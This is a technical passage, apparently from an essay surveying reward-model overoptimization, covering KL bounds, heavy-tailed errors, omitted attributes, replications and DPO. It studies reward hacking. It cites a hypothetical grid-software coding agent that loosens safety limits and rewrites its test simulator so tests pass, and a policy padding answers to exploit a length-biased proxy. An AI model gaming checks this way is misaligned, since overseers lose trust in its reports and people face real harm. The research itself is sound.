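Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the bound is a straight line in d with slope 1.41σ. Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to make σ equal to one, so if those scores were normal, the coefficient α in the best-of-n formula could not exceed 1.41. No tighter bound is possible under these assumptions, because a policy that shifts the whole distribution of gold rewards upward by σ√(2K) has a KL divergence of exactly K.

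The proof does not use the proxy, so the bound holds even for a policy that optimizes the gold reward directly. The same argument applies to the proxy reward when its scores are normal, which helps explain why the proxy rewards of 2022 grew roughly in proportion to d. But the bound keeps rising as K grows, so it cannot explain the fall. Aouad and colleagues also derived a second limit, which depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy and makes the achievable gain level off.

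The proof depends on the normal distribution, or at least on a distribution whose extreme values are rare enough for the average of e^f to be finite. If extreme gold rewards were common enough, that average would be infinite and the bound would not limit anything.

### Noise alone never produces a fall

The simplest imperfect proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise. Let X be the gold reward and Z the noise, both normal with mean zero, and let the proxy reward be X + Z. An optimizer sees only the sum. The expected gold reward of an answer whose proxy reward is c is

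E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To derive this, let k be the fraction on the right. The covariance of X − k(X + Z) with X + Z is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero by the choice of k. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the average of X − k(X + Z) is still zero when X + Z equals c. The average of X given X + Z = c is therefore kc.

If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, k is one half, and on average half of any gain in proxy reward comes from noise. With n = 1,000 and both variances equal to one, the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer has an expected proxy reward of 4.58 and an expected gold reward of 2.29.

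| n | Upper bound σ√(2K) | Gold reward, perfect proxy | Proxy reward, noisy proxy | Gold reward, noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

With a perfect proxy, best-of-n sampling gets within 10% of the theoretical limit at every n in the table. With the noisy proxy, the gain is 29% smaller at each n. The gap between proxy and gold reward widens with n, as it did in the 2022 data, but the gold reward never falls, because it is k times the proxy reward, k is positive, and the expected proxy reward of the best answer always grows with n.

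Gao and colleagues proved this identity in 2022 for normal noise, and an approximate version for noise that stays within narrow limits. Because their own curves fell, they concluded that either the noise in their proxies broke these assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since one can shrink each score towards the average using Bayes' rule. In this example the correction makes the predicted gold reward accurate, but best-of-n sampling still picks the same answer, because halving every proxy score leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Shrinking changes the choice only if some answers have noisier scores than others.

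### When errors have heavy tails

The assumptions can fail if very large errors are less rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Incomes, for example, have a heavy tail, while heights do not.

If the proxy's errors have a heavy enough tail, an answer with an extremely high proxy reward probably owes it to a single enormous error, and its gold reward is likely to be ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They assumed that the error is independent of the gold reward and has a heavy tail, and that the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter. Under these assumptions, if one keeps only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, their average gold reward returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises without limit. *On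 Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a closely related result, in which the effect is weak with normal errors, but proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

Under this account, the curve rises and then falls. A moderate threshold selects better answers than average, while a very high one selects only answers whose proxy reward is high because of error. The curve then levels off at the base policy's average and cannot go below it. Best-of-n sampling favors answers with a higher proxy reward, and if errors are independent of quality, better answers tend to have a higher proxy reward. Selection can therefore favor good answers or ignore quality, but it can't favor bad ones. By contrast, both formulas fitted in 2022 fall below zero and keep falling.

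The paper's main result, that heavy-tailed errors let some policies reach any proxy reward without real improvement, holds even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. A policy can do this by very occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring answer. For example, it might produce answers that score above t with probability 1/t, when the base policy does so with probability 1/t³.

| t | Share of answers above t, base policy | Share, new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
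|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.5 | 0.0017 |

As t grows, the gain in proxy reward stays the same while the KL divergence it requires approaches zero. If the share above t were e^−t instead, the same procedure would gain about one point and require about one nat however large t became. With the heavy tail, 9,999 answers in 10,000 eventually come from the ordinary part of the base policy's distribution, so the average gold reward hardly moves. A cap on KL divergence therefore can't prevent the proxy reward from rising while the gold reward stays nearly flat.

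Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso caution that reinforcement learning need not find such policies, even though they exist. With a fixed penalty, they thought it more likely that both the proxy reward and the KL divergence would grow. Capping the reward would remove this problem but can create another. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue the largest gains.

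If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises the gold reward. When the tails are thinner than exponential, as a normal distribution's are, the best policy under a penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e raised to a multiple of its proxy reward. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus the error, so this factor splits into one part for each. Because the two are independent, the average gold reward rises as if the error were absent. An exactly exponential tail, which the paper also counts as light, is a harder case because the penalized objective has no finite maximum once the penalty is weak enough.

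### What the tails of real reward models look like

Which result applies depends on the reward models people use. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a base policy.

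Sampling rarely finds extreme values, so the study also used an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in reward. By the square-root bound, 13.35 nats could raise the reward by more than five standard deviations if the scores were normally distributed.

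The evidence for light tails is therefore decent but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the study measured the proxy reward, not its error. The error could in principle be heavy-tailed even if the proxy reward is light-tailed, though the researchers thought this unlikely. They also said that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones, but the 2022 curves are evidence against that. If the proxy scores had a tail like 1/t³, the proxy reward of the best answer would have roughly quadrupled between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, but it grew roughly in proportion to d. In 2026 Aouad and colleagues found that optimization against newer reward models behaved much like a choice among normally distributed rewards, which also suggests light tails.

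### Errors that depend on quality

If errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the gold reward should never fall. It fell in the 2022 experiments, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the errors probably depend on quality. A policy that seeks out large errors may find answers with features that people dislike.

Even rare exploits can make the gold reward fall after an initial rise, as an invented example shows. Ordinary answers make up 99% of the base policy's output. Their gold rewards are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, and their proxy rewards equal their gold rewards. The remaining 1% are exploits, which all have a gold reward of −1. Their proxy rewards are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation three. Selection keeps only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

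| Proxy threshold | KL divergence (nats) | Exploits among the answers kept | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 10% | 2.03 |
| 3 | 5.84 | 54% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 6.97 | 97% | −0.83 |
| 5 | 7.65 | 99.9% | −1.00 |

The gold reward rises, peaks and drops well below its starting point, although every distribution in the example is normal. Exploits are still a small minority at a threshold of 2, but the proxy's scores vary three times as much on exploits as on ordinary answers, so exploits dominate among the very highest scores. This is a simple example of extremal Goodhart, because a proxy that is accurate on 99% of typical answers becomes useless at the top of its range. It suggests why a test on typical answers can miss the problem.

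A footnote in the paper gives a different example, in which the proxy is right on average for answers of every quality, but its scores are noisy only for answers of middling quality. The paper states that the gain disappears in the limit, but it tends to one standard deviation, the upper edge of the noisy range, because selection favors the better answers even within that range. The example still supports the general point, since the gain would grow without limit if the noise did not depend on quality.

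Dependence explains the fall but doesn't predict its exact shape. That shape depends on how many exploits the base policy can produce, how bad they are, and how widely the proxy's scores vary on them. Nobody has measured these for the 2022 reward models.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy's errors need not be random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that is correct about everything it includes but omits some things people care about. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent keeps increasing a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

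Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), values chosen here for illustration.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | Total value |
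|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system takes from plentiful attributes and adds to scarce ones, which raises the total value. After the midpoint it keeps doing this, and the total falls below its starting level. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

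They also proved that total value can fall without limit. For any level of total value u, however low, some state has the highest proxy value among the achievable states worth at least u. From that state, the agent can give up a little of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy value, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up below u.

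The argument has two conditions. First, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss in the example stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being reach zero there. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Roughly, this holds when each attribute matters less, or becomes harder to increase, the more of it there is.

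Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small increases in the proxy raise true value if the proxy contains the attributes that yield the most value per unit of resource at the starting point and the agent wastes no resources. If the proxy contains the wrong attributes, true value can fall from the first step. In their model, true value can therefore rise and then fall, decline steadily, or fall without limit, depending on the starting point and how low the omitted attributes can go.

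Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that the curves in this model look very similar to theirs. A reward model reads the whole answer but can still fail to respond to a feature that matters. However, the theoretical model's horizontal axis is time, and it has no equivalent of KL divergence. It predicts that the gold reward may fall, but it does not predict either of the two fitted formulas.

### When the optimizer hits a wall

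Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a geometric explanation without assuming noise or an omitted attribute. They studied small decision problems in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They described each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Each policy is then a point in a space, and all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in which reward increases fastest.

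True and proxy rewards are two such directions, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the shape and can't go further in that direction. It then moves along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

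A two-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let the policy be a point (x, y) that starts at (0, 0), with a wall at x = 1 and a ceiling at y = 3. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y, so the angle between their gradients is about 53 degrees. The point follows the proxy's gradient, (2, 1), and meets the wall at (1, 0.5), where the proxy reward is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. It can no longer increase x, so it moves up the wall, raising the proxy by increasing y. When it reaches the ceiling at (1, 3), the proxy reward has doubled to 5 and the true reward has fallen to −1.

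The result is a hump with a sharp peak. The curve ends when the policy reaches the corner that is best for the proxy, which limits the loss. Each further wall changes the policy's direction again, and the true reward may start to decline at any of these turns. The proxy gains less per unit of distance after every turn, and Karwowski and colleagues showed that this makes a fall more likely as optimization continues.

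"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures how often a fall occurs in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, with up to several hundred states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and a randomly chosen reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. There is little reason to expect the same rate for language models, whose proxies are learned from comparisons and whose space of policies is vastly larger.

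The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, optimization should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the length is 2.24 and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 1 along it, so the rule stops the policy at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

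In the preprint of the same paper, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported that the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to prevent a fall for every true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable estimate of θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues still cited the geometric account as an explanation of why proxy and true reward diverge, but they studied how large the effect is.

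### How much information a safe proxy needs

These accounts leave open whether a designer could write a better proxy. Marklund and colleagues argued in March 2026 that writing one for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information. Their argument covers objectives based on the outcomes an agent brings about, not directly on its actions.

Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two others that have no information about what people want. The first also has no information about the world, and it is mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second is extremely capable and pursues a randomly chosen objective. It is dangerous because it is likely to rearrange the world in a way that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold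 somewhere between the values of these two agents' outcomes.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent reduces the count by loosening the limits, and rewrites the simulator so the tests still pass. The risk of a catastrophic blackout grows while the proxy improves. A designer can forbid a trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

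Their theorem gives the minimum number of bits that a proxy must contain about people's wishes to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the probability that the agent can bring about a given outcome, since a plan that names one safe outcome is useless if circumstances rule it out. If the threshold is 0.5, a random objective yields about 0.01, and each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the first factor is 2.3 bits and the second is one million, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The 2022 reward models learned from at most 90,000 comparisons between two answers, each of which supplies at most one bit.

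Marklund and colleagues believe realistic numbers are much larger. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Such large numbers require safe outcomes to be extremely rare, because the first factor grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. In the example, lowering the value of a random objective from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises that factor only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits.

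The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because reward models work by generalizing from answers they have seen to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value. They argued that the bound shrinks only a little, but their argument supposes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a large group instead nearly always contains at least one attainable outcome, the second factor is close to one and the requirement becomes small.

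Their last result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimization. They add a penalty for moving away from the harmless starting policies, much like the KL penalty in language-model training. If some of the harmless policies are better than others, then for any number of bits, however small, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimization pressure that does better than the starting point. Together with the earlier theorem, this predicts a rise followed by a fall below the starting level. The fall is bounded because every reward in the model lies between −1 and 1. The law guarantees that a suitable amount of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it, and it applies to a well-chosen proxy, not to every proxy a developer might train.

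## Replications with open models and a law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on closed OpenAI models, so other researchers could repeat the design but not the exact runs. Several groups have since repeated the design with public models and also found that the gold reward rose and then fell, and that larger proxies and more data helped. It is still unknown whether α and β would take the same values on other models, because these groups compared the general shape of the curves or measured something else. The 2022 paper also did not establish how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for this in September 2026.

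### The same shape on public models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies how to combine several reward models, but an appendix repeats the 2022 experiment with single ones. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. All of them came from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, close to the size of OpenAI's, and came from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback.

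They took best-of-n sampling as far as n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, against 10 nats in 2022. Drawing and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Even so, the fall in gold reward was hard to see when the proxies had learned from noise-free labels. It appeared when they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, roughly the rate at which human judges disagree. As they varied the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons, the results followed a similar trend to those of 2022. Under PPO they varied only the number of comparisons, and the gold reward again declined during training.

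The 2023 best-of-n result reproduces the 2022 one under somewhat different conditions. Wrong labels make a worse proxy, and worse proxies peak earlier, so a smaller n is enough to show the fall. In 2026 Aouad and colleagues, using newer models, drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The peak gold reward still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

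The 2023 paper also prints some of the answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO against a single reward model named the right airport, then repeatedly called it a major hub for a variety of airlines and a popular destination for travelers from around the world. Coste and colleagues suspected that the proxy rewarded length regardless of content.

Coste and colleagues called their reproduction qualitative and gave no values for α and β. Fitted values would not have been directly comparable, because both coefficients depend on the units of the gold reward, and a different gold reward model has different units unless its scores are rescaled in the same way. The horizontal axis also differs for PPO. They estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the initial and trained models' probabilities, which is accurate only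 while the models are close, and their PPO curves extend to estimates of 150. If that logarithm were 10 for every answer, the KL divergence would be 10 nats and the estimate 50.

One of their side results bears on the 2022 hypothesis that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest held-out loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so chance could hide a real relation, but a developer who chose among these five by loss would have rejected a proxy that held up under optimization.

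### Judges that write their verdicts

Raychev and colleagues changed more of the design. Their proxies were generative reward models, which compare two stories and write a verdict. They trained the gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabeled about 21,800 other pairs to train the proxies. To train the policy, they had it write two stories for each prompt, used a proxy to choose between them, and updated the policy toward the chosen one.

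Ratings are on an Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict trained a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. By the gold ratings, the policy at step 320 would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy at step 460. Across the eight matched settings, the gold rating fell from its peak to the end of training by an average of 130 points when the judge reasoned first and 60 when it gave only a verdict.

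With the reasoning judges, larger policies also peaked after fewer steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results don't conflict, since the larger policies' KL divergence may have grown more with each step. Raychev and colleagues could not check this reliably, because they had smoothed some of their KL records before saving them and could not fully reconstruct how they had processed the rest. They therefore do not offer their fits against KL divergence as evidence.

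They do report a formula fitted to model size. With judges that gave only a verdict, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of about 176. This agrees with the 2022 finding that improvements follow the logarithm of the proxy's size. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients and only 16 data points, each from a single training run.

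The gold judge in this experiment is also a weak stand-in for readers. At the peak of one run with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger language model compare stories from policies trained by the two types of judge. It chose the stories from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's preference for them.

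The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

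Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this literature in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, including an anonymous 2025 paper with the same title and main finding as Raychev and colleagues' study. They call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimizing a simplified objective. They also cite an analysis of best-of-n sampling by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which they say shows that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more qualified account of the same analysis, in which the true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The qualified account fits theory better. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold score gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n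 sampling against it never does harm.

### How much M comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues derived their law for the amount of data from a simplified model and then tested it. The model has a fixed stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers collect M comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing which answers are good or which prompts will come up. A policy then picks a suitable answer based on the comparison results and the prompt.

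M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If an answer isn't in any comparison, the best estimate of its gold reward is still μ, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which the gold reward of a compared answer that suits the prompt exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

To bound Z, take any positive number t. Then e^(tZ) is at most one plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those answers, where R is an answer's gold reward. There are on average at most 2pM such answers, and for a normal distribution each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). Hence

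E[e^(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the expression that led to the bound in the KL divergence K, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t minimizes it. Since the gain must respect both limits,

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

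The logarithm arises because the best of m normal draws lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A developer with M comparisons is in roughly the same position as someone choosing the best of 2pM answers, however much they optimize afterward. The proof doesn't assume the labels are correct, so the bound also holds for noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that one can come close to the bound. Choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With M = 300,000 that means 774 answers and 299,151 pairs, enough to rank all 774. Given a prompt, draw about e^K of the suitable ones at random and pick the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain approaches

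σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))})

Because log √M is half of log M, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about 1.41 of the upper bound. If the labels are noisy, one can rank the answers by the share of comparisons each wins, and the resulting loss disappears as the number of answers grows.

For practical purposes, the law is that the gain grows like the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M.

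### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model generated the answers. The 1,000 training prompts were questions people had asked chatbots on the comparison site LMArena, about a third of them on coding. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues drew 600 answers and paired them into 300 comparisons, for a total of 300,000. For smaller values of M, down to 600, they used fewer prompts.

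They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every M, they tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with tilting, using weights that grow exponentially with the proxy reward. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gains for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peak gains that each fit explains.

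| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The most solid result of the experiment is that the peak gain grows much more slowly than M or √M for every proxy size, both kinds of label and both methods. This held even though the gold rewards were not quite normal. For four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

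### How much the fits prove

The choice between √log M and log M is much less certain. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well with noise-free labels, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favored √log M with noise-free labels.

Log M and √log M are hard to separate because, for M between 600 and 300,000, √log M is almost a linear function of log M. Over that range, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. If the true gains followed log M exactly, a fit with √log M and a free intercept would still reach an R² of about 0.998. Slow power laws would also be hard to rule out. If the gains followed M to the power 0.1, which was not among the four forms, a √log M fit would reach an R² of about 0.98, even though M to the power 0.1 grows by 58% for every hundredfold increase in data.

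The intercept matters because the law in its simple form doesn't have one. If the gain were proportional to √log M, a hundred times as much labeling, from M = 3,000 to 300,000, would multiply it by √(12.6/8.0), an increase of about 25%. That is a strong and useful prediction. With a free intercept, the same hundredfold increase in M could raise the gain by far more or less than 25%, and the fit would be just as good. So a high R² supports the shape of the curve but not the proportionality.

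The prediction also depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues did not estimate. They treat it as a rough measure of how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. If each answer suits only one prompt in a thousand, the upper bound rises by about 81% over the same hundredfold increase, because at 3,000 comparisons a prompt has only about six relevant answers.

Another difficulty is that the numbers of prompts and training steps grew with M, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each proxy made a single pass through its data in batches of 600. The proxy with M = 600 trained on two prompts and received one update, while the one with M = 300,000 trained on 1,000 prompts and received 500 updates. Some of the growth in the peak gain may therefore come from longer training. The 2022 data suggest that longer training doesn't explain all of the growth, because repeating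 the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely helped. But that test used a different model, and a proxy has hardly begun to learn after one update.

### How far to optimize

Aouad and colleagues use the law to recommend that the KL budget K grow in proportion to log(pM). They argue that a developer with a smaller budget misses possible gains, while one with a larger budget risks overoptimization. Doubling the data would then justify 0.69 more nats, or a doubling of n under best-of-n sampling.

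This rule determines how the budget should grow with the amount of data, but not its size, which also depends on p. With M = 300,000 and p = 1, log(pM) is 12.6 nats, or about n = 815,000 in best-of-n sampling. With p = 0.001, it is 5.7 nats, or about n = 815. A developer who doesn't know p can still start from a budget that works and use the rule to adjust it as more data arrive.

The warning about larger budgets does not follow from the theorem, whose bound stays flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy equal to the average gold reward of each answer given the comparisons. For any policy that relies on the same comparisons, the average gold reward then equals the average proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy harder can only raise the gold reward or leave it unchanged. The evidence that larger budgets can lower the gold reward comes from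 experiments like those of 2022, where the proxies were imperfect in ways the theoretical model excludes.

The experiment did not test the recommendation either. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of each peak against M, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. They also located the peaks with the gold reward, which developers don't have in practice. They trained no policy, since best-of-n sampling and tilting both work on a fixed pool of the base policy's answers. With 8,192 answers in the pool, the KL divergence can't exceed 8.0 nats for best-of-n sampling or 9.0 for tilting, while reinforcement learning often goes further. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

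Combining the recommendation with the 2022 best-of-n formula gives a further check. In that formula, the peak's height is α/2 times its distance d. If the height grows like √log M, as the law claims, and the KL divergence at the peak grows like log M, as the recommendation implies, then d also grows like √log M and α must be the same for every amount of data. More comparisons would then help only by lowering β, which would fall by about 29% between M = 600 and M = 300,000.

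I doubt that α, the initial slope, stays constant when there is little data, because a proxy that has learned almost nothing should produce almost no early gain. The 2022 proxies had learned almost nothing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Either the peak moves out at a different rate from the one recommended, or the 2022 formula doesn't describe these curves, or the simple law holds only above some minimum amount of data. Fitting α and β to the full best-of-n curves that Aouad and colleagues plotted for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons would help to decide between these possibilities.

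## Direct preference methods

Direct preference methods train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023 and became popular because it is simpler and needs less computation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and two related methods still overoptimize, even without a separate proxy reward. Quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, as it does with a separate reward model. Tests on newer models in 2025 found the same pattern.

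### The reward inside the policy

DPO starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is an answer's reward, the best policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) + constant

The constant depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The first term, called the implicit reward, is high for answers that the policy produces more often than the base policy does. DPO puts the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers into the loss that normally trains a reward model, and changes the language model's parameters to lower that loss. The policy and the reward model are then the same network.

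Rafailov and colleagues wrote DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as a single loss, the average of g(x) over all pairs, where x is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The methods differ only in g.

| Method | g(x) | Loss at x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | At x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
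| IPO | (x − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the policy equals the base policy and x is zero for every pair. DPO's loss keeps falling as x grows, so training keeps pushing x up, but with less and less force. SLiC stops pushing x up once it reaches one, and IPO pulls x back if it goes past one. The SLiC in the table is an adapted version. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the original 2023 loss, which leaves out the base policy and adds a term that keeps the chosen answers probable.

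Developers choose this β before training, and it plays the same role as λ in the KL penalty of reinforcement learning. It is unrelated to the β of the 2022 curves, which is fitted to data. For x to reach one, the chosen answer must gain 1/β nats of log-probability relative to the rejected one, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. A smaller β should therefore let the policy move further from the base policy.

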